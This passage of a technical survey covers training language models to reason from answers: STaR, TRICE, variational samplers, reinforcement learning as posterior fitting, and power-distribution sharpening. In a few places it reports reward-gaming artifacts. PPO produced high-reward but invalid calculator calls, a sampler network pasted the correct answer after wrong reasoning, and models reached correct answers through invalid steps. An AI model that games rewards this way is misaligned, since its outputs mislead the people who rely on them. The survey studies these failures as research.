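The simplest approximation is to let the model attempt each question and keep the traces that end in the right answer. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *STaR* with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. In each round, they fine-tuned the original model on the successful traces, then used the fine-tuned model to generate traces for the next round. When the model got a question wrong, they put the correct answer in the prompt, asked for a trace that led to it, and trained on that trace with the answer removed from the prompt. Sampling traces with the answer in the prompt roughly approximates sampling from the posterior.

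STaR reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions, and 68.8% without the hints. GPT-J reached 60.0% when fine-tuned to answer directly, and GPT-3, which is 30 times larger, reached 73.0%. STaR solved 10.7% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, compared with 5.8% for direct answers, and the hints made little difference.

STaR approximately maximizes the expected number of correct answers, and so $m(a \mid x)$ for each question rather than $\log m(a \mid x)$. Phan and colleagues point out that training can therefore leave questions unsolved if the model rarely answers them correctly. Since $\nabla m = m\, \nabla \log m$, a question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time gets only a hundredth of the weight it would have under the log-likelihood.

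TRICE maximizes the average log-likelihood with a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler that stores one trace for each question. At each step the model generates a new trace, which replaces the stored one if its answer is correct. Training then uses the stored trace if it is correct, so a hard question with a correct trace in storage keeps contributing even when new attempts fail. A correction based on failed attempts reduces the noise in the gradient as the model improves.

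Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on Google's PaLM 2-M, tuning only a set of vectors placed before the question. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 varied tasks. Rejection sampling here means drawing four new traces per question and training on the correct ones.

| Training method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K | GSM8K, vote among 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 70.4 | 19.4 | – |
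| Human-written solutions | – | 58.6 | 73.8 |
| STaR | 62.0 | 53.5 | 60.1 |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6 | 77.9 | 87.0 |
| TRICE | 72.8 | 74.7 | 82.3 |

On GSM8K, rejection sampling and TRICE did much better than training on human-written solutions, but STaR, which also uses self-generated traces, did worse. The evidence for TRICE's more elaborate sampler is mixed, since TRICE clearly did best on BIG-Bench Hard but simple rejection sampling beat it on GSM8K. The researchers suspect that STaR did poorly on BIG-Bench Hard because it memorized one set of traces, as most tasks had only 150 training examples.

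### Training a sampler

Waiting for a model to succeed by chance is slow on hard questions. A second network that sees the answer might find good traces sooner. Phan and colleagues trained such a network, but it first learned to write empty traces. With more careful tuning, it copied the model's usual reasoning until the end, then pasted in the correct answer. In one example, it calculated that a man had lost \$10,000 on a house, then gave the correct answer, a \$70,000 profit.

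Hu and colleagues used a generative flow network objective, which trains a sampler to produce each trace with probability proportional to a reward. Their reward is $p(z, a \mid x)$, which is proportional to the posterior, so a perfectly trained sampler would draw from the posterior. They call this amortized inference because the heavy computation happens in training, and each later trace takes only ordinary text generation. For reasoning tasks, the sampler receives only the question, so it also works on questions without a known answer.

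They trained GPT-J on addition and subtraction with 50 worked demonstrations and 1,000 question–answer pairs. The model could use a calculator that handled two numbers at a time. The model solved 95.2% of problems with three numbers and 40.7% of problems with five, which were longer than any in training. Supervised fine-tuning solved 72.1% and 12.8%. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, solved 30.6% and 5.6%, and it produced high-reward traces that weren't valid calculator calls. The second task was to judge whether sentences from movie reviews were subjective. The method beat supervised fine-tuning with 20 labeled examples (81.1% against 69.1%) but not with 50 (87.7% against 89.7%).

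Zhou and colleagues returned to a separate network with the answer in its prompt, $q(z \mid x, a)$, and the multi-trace version of the lower bound. Maximizing the bound with respect to $q$ minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(z \mid x, a))$, which is an average over $q$'s own samples. They found that this could lead to traces that leak the answer, so they instead minimized the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p(z \mid x, a) \,\|\, q)$. In practice, this means training $q$ on the reasoning model's traces, weighting each trace by how often it leads to the correct answer.

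The trained $q$ then generated eight traces per question. The researchers weighted each trace based on how often it led to a correct answer and on the ratio $p(z \mid x)/q(z \mid x, a)$. That ratio is extremely noisy for traces of thousands of tokens, so they used its per-token geometric mean instead. This reduces the noise but introduces bias, so the practical method only approximates the bound.

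Qwen3-4B-Base trained with the method averaged 55.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 51.4% with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 17,000 examples. The gain was smaller for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from 70.3% to 72.0%. The 4B model's average fell to 48.2% when its extra traces came from a sampler that didn't see the answer, so showing the sampler the answer mattered. However, the training data already included long traces from stronger models, so this didn't test whether a model can learn to reason from answers alone.

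### Newer evidence on showing the answer

Results from 2026 on answer hints are mixed. *Efficient LLM Reasoning via Variational Posterior Guidance with Efficiency Awareness* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs one network with and without the reference answer, and trains it to imitate, without the answer, the efficient traces it writes when given the answer. Compared with the strongest alternatives, this raised a combined efficiency score by 8.7% for a 1.5B model and 12.4% for a 7B model.

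Results are worse for on-policy self-distillation, in which a student model writes a response and a frozen copy of the same model acts as its teacher. The teacher is given extra information, such as a worked solution, and the student is trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), students did better when the teacher was given only the problem, by 1.4 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters, 15.2 at 4 billion and 8.6 at 8 billion. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), giving the teacher only the final answer lowered average accuracy by 3.7 to 5.0 points, and was less useful than giving it the solution to an unrelated problem.

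*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, suggests as an explanation that a teacher model stops expressing doubt when it is given the answer. That makes it a poor guide for a student model that still has to find the answer. This change also shows why a model with the answer in its prompt differs from the posterior. The posterior reweights the traces the model would write from the question alone, including those with doubts and detours, whereas a model prompted with the answer may write quite different traces.

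### Reinforcement learning as fitting the posterior

Zhou and colleagues also show that two common training methods fit the same framework. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model $p$ generates traces with answers, and training keeps the correct ones. Considering only the part of the gradient that concerns the trace, the average update direction for the model in training, $p_\theta$, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\left[p(a \mid x, z)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(z \mid x)\right] = -\,m(a \mid x)\, \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p(z \mid x, a) \,\|\, p_\theta(z \mid x)\right).$$

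By Bayes' rule, $p(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z)$ equals $m(a \mid x)$ times the posterior, and the rest follows from the definition of the KL divergence. The update therefore moves the model toward the posterior over successful traces in proportion to its current accuracy on the question.

Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise has the same gradient when $p$ is the current model. This result holds only at the current parameters, because the posterior changes after every update. It also assumes no penalty for moving away from a reference model.

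GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, divides the rewards by their standard deviation among the responses to a question, which changes the weight. For the log-likelihood the weight is always 1:

| Objective | Weight on the KL gradient | Accuracy 50% | Accuracy 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling or 0–1 reward | $m$ | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| GRPO | $\sqrt{m/(1-m)}$ | 1 | 0.10 |

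This is the bias toward easier questions that Zhou and colleagues describe, and it is a bias only relative to the log-likelihood. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the same objectives as weights on $\nabla m$, which divides each weight in the table by $m$ but leaves the updates unchanged. On that scale, ordinary reinforcement learning weights all questions equally, and GRPO gives a question with 1% accuracy about five times the weight of one with 50%. GRPO therefore emphasizes hard questions more than ordinary reinforcement learning does, but less than the log-likelihood does.

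The 2026 paper also connects the log-likelihood to repeated sampling:

$$\nabla \log m = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\, \nabla\, \text{pass@}k.$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. To include more terms, the paper's method, MaxRL, averages the gradient over the correct responses instead of dividing by the total number of responses. With $N$ responses per question, this gives the first $N$ terms on average. This is close to the rejection sampling that Phan and colleagues used as a baseline in 2023. On mathematics problems with a perfect checker, MaxRL made repeated sampling up to 20 times more efficient than GRPO did. *ANCORA* (2026) uses a similar normalization and reports no large or consistent difference from GRPO's normalization in early runs, which were not a controlled comparison.

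Reweighting the attempts can't help with a question on which every attempt fails. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, 16 samples include a correct one only 1.6% of the time. This difficulty is the main argument for answer hints, despite their problems.

### Right answers from wrong steps

The posterior favors traces that lead to the right answer, whether or not their steps are valid. Suppose a question has five options. If 5% of a model's traces are sound and always give the right answer, while the other 95% amount to guessing and are right one time in five, correct guesses make up 79% of the posterior.

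Repeated rounds of expectation-maximization would help in principle. Sound traces succeed five times as often as bad ones, so their share would rise from 5% to 21%, 57% and 87% over three rounds. But this assumes that bad traces continue to lead to the right option only by chance. Training on a bad trace followed by the right option also teaches the model to choose that option after that trace, and once the model has memorized the answer, the bad trace succeeds every time.

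Zelikman and colleagues saw a related problem when they sampled at higher temperatures to collect more correct answers. More traces reached correct answers by incorrect reasoning, and on arithmetic the written steps degenerated into nonsense. In one example from Phan and colleagues, the question stated that loquats were the cheapest of three fruits, but a TRICE-trained model wrote that apples cost less than loquats and still chose the right option. Phan and colleagues found such cases much less often on GSM8K, where a wrong method is less likely to produce the right number.

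Filtering by answers can still improve the reasoning on average. In a small study by Zelikman and colleagues, crowdworkers compared explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. They were 30% more likely to rank the STaR explanation above the earlier one. But persuasive explanations can be invalid, and simple automatic checks miss many errors. On the artificial problems in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), where every step can be checked, 95% of the invalid traces behind correct answers passed all the shallow checks on 15-step problems, and 51% did on 23-step problems.

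### What the trained model does with a new question

These methods work in many settings, but their success doesn't show that the trained models reason by inferring latent traces. The known answer guides only the training, and on a new question the model still samples its trace from $p(z \mid x)$. The method of Zhou and colleagues uses the network that approximates the posterior only during training.

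Zelikman and colleagues justify filtering as approximate reward maximization, while Phan and colleagues interpret the same procedure as a biased form of expectation-maximization. Both interpretations describe the same weight updates and the same resulting model, so we can't identify the mechanism from the mathematical derivation either.

Training can build inference into a model in a weaker sense. If the maximization step were perfect, sampling from the new model on a training question would be equivalent to sampling from the old model's posterior. Hu and colleagues aim for this directly. They tested their objective on a task with a known target, drawing integers uniformly from 0 to 100, and the KL divergence from the target fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001. Nobody can compute the target for long reasoning traces. Higher accuracy on new questions would not show that the model samples from the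 posterior, because learning more reliable procedures would also raise accuracy.

Some systems run variational inference while they answer. The model in *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) alternates between writing a trace and adjusting a vector that represents its overall approach, using updates derived from a variational lower bound. This inference is explicitly programmed, but we can't tell from an ordinary language model's benchmark score whether the model does anything similar internally.

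## Sharpening whole sequences: definition and predictions

The training methods described so far need questions with known answers, whereas sharpening needs only the base model's own probabilities. Sharpening improves accuracy only if the outputs to which the model assigns high probability also tend to be correct. Huang and colleagues worked out when training can sharpen a model and how many samples this takes.

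### Training toward the most likely response

Huang and colleagues argue that a model can improve without outside information because the gain is computational. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that a model can't learn anything new about the world by processing its own outputs. But a model can score a complete response much more easily than it can find the mode, so there may be good responses that it scores highly but rarely writes.

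Their main score, or self-reward, is the log-probability of the complete response, $\log p(y \mid x)$. Let $y^\star(x)$ be the response with the highest score. They call a model $(\epsilon, \delta)$-sharpened if it gives $y^\star(x)$ a probability of at least $1 - \delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of questions. In practice, any probability above 1/2 is enough. Each token of $y^\star(x)$ is then more probable than all the alternatives combined, so greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, finds $y^\star(x)$.

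They analyze two families of algorithms:

- SFT-Sharpening samples $N$ responses to each question, keeps the most probable one, and fine-tunes the model on the responses it kept. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning.
- RLHF-Sharpening uses reinforcement learning with $\log p(y \mid x)$ as the reward and a penalty for moving away from the base model. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, although no human feedback is involved here.

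Both depend on coverage, meaning how much probability the base model already gives to the best response. Huang and colleagues measure it with the coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{p(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right],$$

which is the number of samples it takes on average to draw the best response once. For the library question, where the most probable output has a probability of 0.340, it takes about three. For a response of a thousand tokens with a probability of 0.99 each, it takes about 23,000, and if each token has a probability of 0.98, about 600 million. A looser definition, which also accepts responses that score almost as well as the best one, needs much less coverage.

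In the worst case, any algorithm that draws a fixed number of responses per question needs a total number of samples roughly proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon^2$. SFT-Sharpening achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, if $\delta$ is fixed and the model is flexible enough to represent the distribution it is learning. Adapting the number of responses to each question reduces the factor $1/\epsilon^2$ to $1/\epsilon$.

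RLHF-Sharpening can work with two responses per question, though it also needs the best response to be more probable than every other by a fixed factor. With deliberate exploration, it can avoid the dependence on coverage when the scores of some responses provide a lot of information about the scores of others. The paper's example is a simple model whose log-probabilities are linear in a known set of features, apart from normalization. In this model, exploration needs a number of samples polynomial in the number of features, whereas SFT-Sharpening can need exponentially many. It's unclear how much of this advantage carries over to large language models.

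These guarantees all concern probability, not correctness. Huang and colleagues use the term "sharpening mechanism" for the link between a model's certainty and the quality of its responses, and they treat that link as a separate empirical question.

### The power distribution

The power distribution is a gradual version of the same idea. With an exponent $\alpha > 1$, its formula is

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)^\alpha \,/\, Z_\alpha(x).$$

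The constant $Z_\alpha(x)$ is the total of the numerator over all possible outputs, so the new probabilities sum to 1.

If one output is twice as probable as another under the base model, it is 4 times as probable at $\alpha = 2$ and 16 times at $\alpha = 4$. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the most probable output remains.

The table applies this to the library question, where the correct answer is 19.

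| Output | Base model | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 4$ | $\alpha = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A, then 19 | 0.315 | 0.366 | 0.382 | 0.227 |
| Trace B, then 19 | 0.225 | 0.187 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Trace C, then 19 | 0.060 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Trace C, then 5 | 0.340 | 0.427 | 0.518 | 0.772 |
| Trace A or B, then 5 | 0.060 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Total for 19 | 0.600 | 0.566 | 0.482 | 0.228 |

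Sharpening hurts here because the probability of the correct answer is split between two good traces. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes the opposite situation, where sharpening helps. A correct output is more probable than any single incorrect one, but the incorrect ones have more probability in total. If one correct output has probability 0.30 and seven incorrect ones have 0.10 each, accuracy rises from 30% to 56% at $\alpha = 2$ and 92% at $\alpha = 4$.

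### Why lowering the temperature is different

Low-temperature sampling also raises probabilities to a power, with $\alpha = 1/T$, but does so one token at a time. Karan and Du prove that the result is generally not the power distribution.

Consider a candidate $s$ for the next token, and let $w$ stand for everything that might follow it. The model's probability for $s$ is a sum over all these continuations, and low-temperature sampling raises that sum to a power. The power distribution instead raises the probability of each complete output to the power and then adds up the results. Leaving out the normalization, the weights on $s$ are

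$$\text{power distribution: } \sum_w p(s, w)^\alpha \qquad\qquad \text{low temperature: } \Big(\sum_w p(s, w)\Big)^\alpha.$$

For $\alpha > 1$, the sum of powers is smaller than the power of the sum unless a single continuation has all the probability. The power distribution therefore penalizes a token whose probability is spread over many continuations.

A two-token example shows that sampling from the power distribution differs from low-temperature sampling. Let $p(ab) = 0.44$ and $p(ba) = p(bb) = 0.28$, with $aa$ impossible, and set $\alpha = 2$. Under the power distribution, the first token $a$ has weight $0.44^2 = 0.194$ and $b$ has weight $0.28^2 + 0.28^2 = 0.157$, so $a$ is more likely. Low-temperature sampling makes $b$ more likely, because its weight becomes $(0.28 + 0.28)^2 = 0.314$ while the weight of $a$ is still 0.194.

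| Output | Base model | Power distribution, $\alpha = 2$ | Low temperature, $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | 0.44 | 0.553 | 0.382 |
| $ba$ | 0.28 | 0.224 | 0.309 |
| $bb$ | 0.28 | 0.224 | 0.309 |

Lowering the temperature makes the most probable output less likely. It also lowers the average log-probability of the outputs from −1.07 to −1.10, while the power distribution raises it to −1.02. Greedy decoding misses $ab$ on the base model because it starts with $b$, but it would find $ab$ on the power distribution, where $ab$ has a probability above 1/2.

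This reversal is possible but not typical. In *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, Tomihari and Sato (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, on the 500 competition problems in MATH500. Sampling at a temperature of 0.25 raised the average log-probability per token from −0.32 to −0.06.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, give the exact relation between the two methods. The next-token probabilities of the power distribution are

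$$p_\alpha(s \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto p(s \mid x, y_{<t})^\alpha\, \zeta(s), \qquad \zeta(s) = \sum_w p(w \mid x, y_{<t}, s)^\alpha.$$

The first factor is the low-temperature weight. The second measures how concentrated the continuations are after $s$. In the example, $\zeta(a) = 1$ because only one continuation is possible, and $\zeta(b) = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. The two methods agree whenever $\zeta$ is the same for every candidate, including at the last token, where no continuation remains. Computing $\zeta$ exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, so practical samplers only approximate the power distribution.

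### Two objectives with the same solution

The power distribution is also the solution to an optimization problem. Suppose we want a distribution $q$ over outputs that favors probable outputs but keeps some variety, measured by its entropy $H(q) = -\sum_y q(y) \log q(y)$. Let the weight on variety be $1/\alpha$. For a fixed question,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y)] + \tfrac{1}{\alpha} H(q) = -\tfrac{1}{\alpha} \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)^\alpha} = -\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\alpha) + \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \log Z_\alpha.$$

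The last step replaces $p(y)^\alpha$ with $Z_\alpha\, p_\alpha(y)$. Only the KL term depends on $q$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $q = p_\alpha$. This derivation is from *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026).

Reinforcement learning leads to the same place if the reward is the base model's log-probability and the penalty for leaving the base model has weight $\beta$. Since $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -H(q) - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y)]$,

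$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = (1 + \beta)\left(\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(y)] + \frac{\beta}{1 + \beta} H(q)\right).$$

This is the first objective multiplied by a constant, with $1/\alpha = \beta/(1+\beta)$, or $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$. A penalty of $\beta = 1$ gives $\alpha = 2$, and $\beta = 1/3$ gives $\alpha = 4$. Tomihari and Sato point out that the power distribution is therefore the ideal result of the RLHF-Sharpening that Huang and colleagues studied.

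RLVR has a different solution because it rewards correctness. With a reward $v(y)$ of 1 for correct outputs and 0 for the rest, the best distribution is proportional to $p(y)\, e^{v(y)/\beta}$. This multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of the correct library answer rises from 0.60 to 0.92, and traces A, B and C keep their relative shares among the correct outputs. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the distribution approaches the posterior given a correct answer. So in the ideal case, RLVR does not sharpen the distribution among correct outputs. Real training may still sharpen it, since training samples from the model and never reaches the exact optimum.

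### How accuracy depends on the exponent

Let $f(y)$ be any numerical property of an output, such as its length, and let $\mathbb{E}_\alpha$ denote an average under the power distribution for one question. Since $\log p_\alpha(y) = \alpha \log p(y) - \log Z_\alpha$, and the derivative of $\log Z_\alpha$ is $\mathbb{E}_\alpha[\log p]$,

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} \log p_\alpha(y) = \log p(y) - \mathbb{E}_\alpha[\log p].$$

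As $\alpha$ increases, an output gains probability if its log-probability is above the current average and loses probability if it is below. Multiplying by $f(y)\, p_\alpha(y)$ and summing over outputs gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} \mathbb{E}_\alpha[f] = \mathrm{Cov}_\alpha(f, \log p).$$

More sharpening therefore raises the average of any property that correlates positively with log-probability and lowers the average of any that correlates negatively. If $f$ is $\log p$, the covariance is a variance, so the average log-probability never falls as $\alpha$ rises. The entropy of the power distribution changes at the rate $-\alpha\, \mathrm{Var}_\alpha(\log p)$, so it never rises with $\alpha$.

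For accuracy, let $f$ be 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, and write $P(\alpha)$ for the probability of a correct output. The covariance becomes

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1 - P)\, \delta(\alpha), \qquad \delta(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_\alpha[\log p \mid \text{correct}] - \mathbb{E}_\alpha[\log p \mid \text{incorrect}].$$

A little more sharpening raises accuracy if $\delta$, the mean log-probability of correct outputs minus that of incorrect ones, is positive, and lowers it if $\delta$ is negative. As sharpening increases, accuracy $P$ changes at the rate $P(1-P)\,\delta$. The factor $P(1-P)$ is largest at an accuracy of 50% and zero when the model is always right or always wrong. Dividing the rate by this factor gives $\delta$, which is the rate at which the log-odds of a correct output change.

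The gap can change sign as $\alpha$ grows. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap's rate of change with respect to $\alpha$ is the variance of $\log p$ among correct outputs minus the variance among incorrect ones. The paper also shows that the gap converges to the log-probability of the most probable correct output minus that of the most probable incorrect one. For the library question, the gap is −0.006 at $\alpha = 1$ and −0.19 at $\alpha = 2$, and it converges to −0.08.

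For some questions, accuracy is highest at an intermediate exponent. Suppose one correct output has a probability of 0.35, one incorrect output has 0.36, and 29 other incorrect outputs have 0.01 each. Sharpening to $\alpha = 2$ nearly eliminates the 29 unlikely errors, which raises accuracy from 35% to 48%. Larger exponents mostly shift probability from the correct output to the slightly likelier incorrect one, so accuracy falls to 39% at $\alpha = 16$ and approaches zero as $\alpha$ grows.

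The covariance compares different outputs for the same question. If a model assigns higher probability to its outputs on easy questions than on hard ones, probability and correctness will be correlated across a benchmark, but this correlation alone doesn't mean that sharpening will help.

Tomihari and Sato checked the identity with artificial rewards built to correlate with log-probability to varying degrees. The gain from approximate power sampling grew roughly linearly with the covariance. In a network with random weights, power sampling raised the average log-probability per token from −13.4 to −12.4, but accuracy on MATH500 stayed at zero, as expected from the formula when $P = 0$.

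### Adjusting the exponent for each question

If the gap differs between questions, so does the best exponent. Xiao and colleagues tested this on 20 random MATH500 questions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They tried exponents of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and generated 16 responses per question at each exponent in every run. Accuracy on one question was highest at an exponent of 16, while accuracy on another reached 100% at 2. Average accuracy was 13 percentage points lower with $\alpha = 2$ for every question than with the best exponent for each question, and 17 points lower with $\alpha = 4$. These figures probably overstate the loss, because the highest of five noisy estimates tends to be too high.

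Their method, Adaptive Power Sampling, estimates which way to move the exponent while the model is answering. It can't compute $\delta$, since that would require knowing which responses are correct, so it uses agreement between responses instead:

1. Draw four responses, starting with $\alpha = 4$.
2. For each response, calculate the share of the other responses that give the same answer, and standardize its log-probability.
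3. Compute the covariance between these two quantities. Add twice this value to $\alpha$, keeping the result between 1 and 8.
4. Repeat until the budget of 12 responses runs out or the covariance is close to zero. Spend anything left at the final exponent, and return the most frequent answer among the responses drawn at that exponent.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method scored 81.4% on MATH500, compared with 74.8% for power sampling with a fixed exponent of 4. It also scored higher on HumanEval's programming problems (62.8% vs. 57.3%) and GPQA Diamond's graduate-level science questions (42.9% vs. 38.9%).

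This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting the exponent. Adaptive Power Sampling returns a vote among several responses, while the fixed-exponent scores match those Karan and Du reported for single responses. A fairer baseline would be a vote among 12 responses at $\alpha = 4$. One ablation comes close, scoring 58.5% on HumanEval with a budget of four responses. The first batch uses up that budget, so the exponent never changes and the score reflects voting alone. A budget of 16 gave 64.6%, but this increase combines the effects of adaptation and a larger vote.

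Agreement is also an imperfect substitute for correctness. If a wrong answer is both common and likely, the method will sharpen toward it.

Xiao and colleagues also applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where correctness is known during training. GRPO learns from differences in reward between responses to the same question, and these are largest on average when half of the responses are correct. So for each question, they chose the exponent that brought accuracy closest to 50% and trained on responses drawn with it. After 80 updates, Qwen2.5-7B trained this way reached 57.6% on MATH500, compared with 52.0% with ordinary GRPO, but training took 41% longer. With about the same training time as ordinary GRPO, it reached 54.2%.

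### Testable predictions

If sequence-level sharpening explains better reasoning, the improved model should behave like a power distribution of the base model. This has several consequences that researchers can check:

- **Repeated samples agree more.** The chance that two complete outputs are identical never falls as $\alpha$ rises. For the library question it goes from 27% to 35% at $\alpha = 2$. Final answers need not follow at first. The chance that two of them match goes from 52% to 51% at $\alpha = 2$ and 50% at $\alpha = 4$, because sharpening is moving probability from the more common answer to the less common one. It then rises to 65% at $\alpha = 16$ and approaches 100%.
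- **Where sharpening helps, likelier outputs for the same question are more often correct.** The change in log-odds between the base model and a given $\alpha$ is the integral of $\delta$ over that range, so an improvement requires a positive gap somewhere along the way. Researchers can measure the gap at $\alpha = 1$ with ordinary samples from the base model.
- **Diversity falls.** Entropy goes down, and under extreme sharpening every sample is the same, so pass@k is no higher than pass@1. Mild sharpening can still raise pass@k, because for a single question pass@k depends only on the accuracy of one sample. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, trained models to match the power distribution and found that a modest amount of this training did raise pass@k.
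- **Shorter outputs gain, if their tokens are about as predictable as those of longer ones.** Suppose that half of a model's outputs involve 10 coin-flip choices and the other half involve 20. At $\alpha = 2$, the shorter ones make up 99.9% of the total. Huang and colleagues saw a related effect when they picked the most probable of several responses from GPT-3.5. On grade-school mathematics, this favored short responses with too little reasoning, and accuracy fell as the number of candidates grew. But length alone doesn't settle the matter, since a long output with very predictable tokens can be more probable than a short one. In Karan and Du's experiments on MATH500, responses from approximate power sampling averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model.
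- **Outputs with zero base probability never appear.** Standard language models give every token some probability, so exact zeros are rare, but very unlikely outputs should become rarer still. At $\alpha = 2$, an output gains probability only if its base probability is higher than the chance that two samples from the base model are identical. RLVR with a KL penalty can't create outputs from zero probability either, so this prediction doesn't separate it from sharpening. The order of the outputs does. The power distribution never changes which of two outputs is more probable, whereas a reward for correctness can lift an unlikely correct output above a likely wrong one.

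## Experiments that draw answers from the sharpened distribution

Nobody can sample exactly from the power distribution for real reasoning traces, so researchers approximate it in three main ways, usually with an exponent of $\alpha = 4$. Karan and Du repeatedly rewrite the end of a text, and Ji and colleagues look ahead before choosing how to continue. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) extends many candidate texts in parallel. All three methods score far above ordinary sampling on standard benchmarks, but it is less clear that they do so because they sample from the power distribution.

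### Rewriting the end of a text

Metropolis–Hastings is a general method for sampling from a distribution whose normalizing constant is unknown. It proposes a change to the current sample, then accepts or rejects the change using a ratio of probabilities in which the constant cancels. Karan and Du apply it to text as follows:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens with the base model at a temperature of $1/\alpha = 0.25$.
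2. Pick a random position in the text so far, keep everything before it, and write the rest again at the same temperature.
3. Replace the old text $y$ with the new text $y'$ with probability
$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y' \mid x)^\alpha\, q(y \mid y')}{p(y \mid x)^\alpha\, q(y' \mid y)}\right\},$$
where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ from $y$.
4. After ten attempts, add the next block and repeat, up to 16 blocks.

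With enough attempts at each stage, the result would follow the power distribution. Nobody knows how many attempts are enough, but ten is a small number for a text of several hundred tokens.

The acceptance rule is simpler than it looks. The proposals come from the base model at temperature $1/\alpha$, so $q$ contains the same factors $p^\alpha$ as the target, and they cancel. What remains is the ratio of two products of

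$$Z_t = \sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t})^\alpha,$$

one along the new ending and one along the old. $Z_t$ is close to 1 when the model is nearly certain of the next token. At $\alpha = 4$ it is 0.66 for a 90–10 choice and 0.125 for a coin flip. So a new ending tends to replace the old one if the model was more certain along the way.

Karan and Du estimate that the method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500. Running time increases by a larger factor, because each attempt has to finish before the next can start. Azizi and colleagues measured 16 to 28 times the usual running time on the same benchmark.

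### Looking ahead

Low-temperature sampling leaves out the factor $\zeta(s)$, which measures how concentrated the continuations are after token $s$. Ji and colleagues rewrite it as an average over continuations $w$ drawn from the base model:

$$\zeta(s) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\left[p(w \mid x, y_{<t}, s)^{\alpha - 1}\right].$$

This makes it possible to estimate $\zeta$ by sampling. At each step, their method takes the eight most probable candidates, generates eight continuations of each, and averages the expression in brackets. It then multiplies each candidate's low-temperature weight by its estimate and draws one candidate at random. To save time, the method works in blocks of 192 tokens and can cut the continuations short.

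Dividing one noisy estimate by a sum of others introduces a bias that shrinks inversely with the number of continuations. The jackknife, a standard correction, recomputes the result with each continuation left out in turn, so that the bias shrinks inversely with the square of that number. Without the jackknife, accuracy fell by an average of 4.29%.

Their toy example shows how looking ahead can improve accuracy. A model asked for 2 + 2 starts by planning 40% of the time and by guessing 60% of the time. Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55% of the time, so the model is right 71% of the time overall. At a temperature of 0.25, it guesses 84% of the time, and its accuracy rises only to 74%. Under the power distribution with $\alpha = 4$, the most probable output is a plan followed by the right answer, and accuracy is 86%.

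### Growing many candidates at once

Azizi and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which maintains a population of weighted samples called particles. Their particles are 64 texts, which the sampler generates in parallel at a temperature of 0.25. After every token, it multiplies each text's weight by $p^\alpha/q$, the ratio between the target and the distribution that produced the token. At this temperature, the ratio is again $Z_t$, whichever token the sampler drew. They prove that no other way of choosing tokens without looking ahead has this property, so this one keeps the noise in individual weight updates to a minimum.

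The weights still diverge because some texts involve more uncertainty than others. Each choice between two equally likely options cuts a text's weight to one eighth. If one text has ten more such choices than another and everything else is equal, its weight is about a billion times smaller.

To deal with this, the sampler tracks the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i W_i^2},$$

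where the $W_i$ are the weights after rescaling to sum to 1. It equals 64 when all the weights are equal and 1 when one text has all the weight. Every 64 tokens, if the ESS is below 32, the sampler copies texts with high weights, drops those with low weights and resets the weights. At the end it returns one text at random in proportion to its weight. It also raises $\alpha$ gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised accuracy from 74.0% to 76.2%, and turning off the copying step lowered it to 72.6%.

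### Scores against the base model and GRPO

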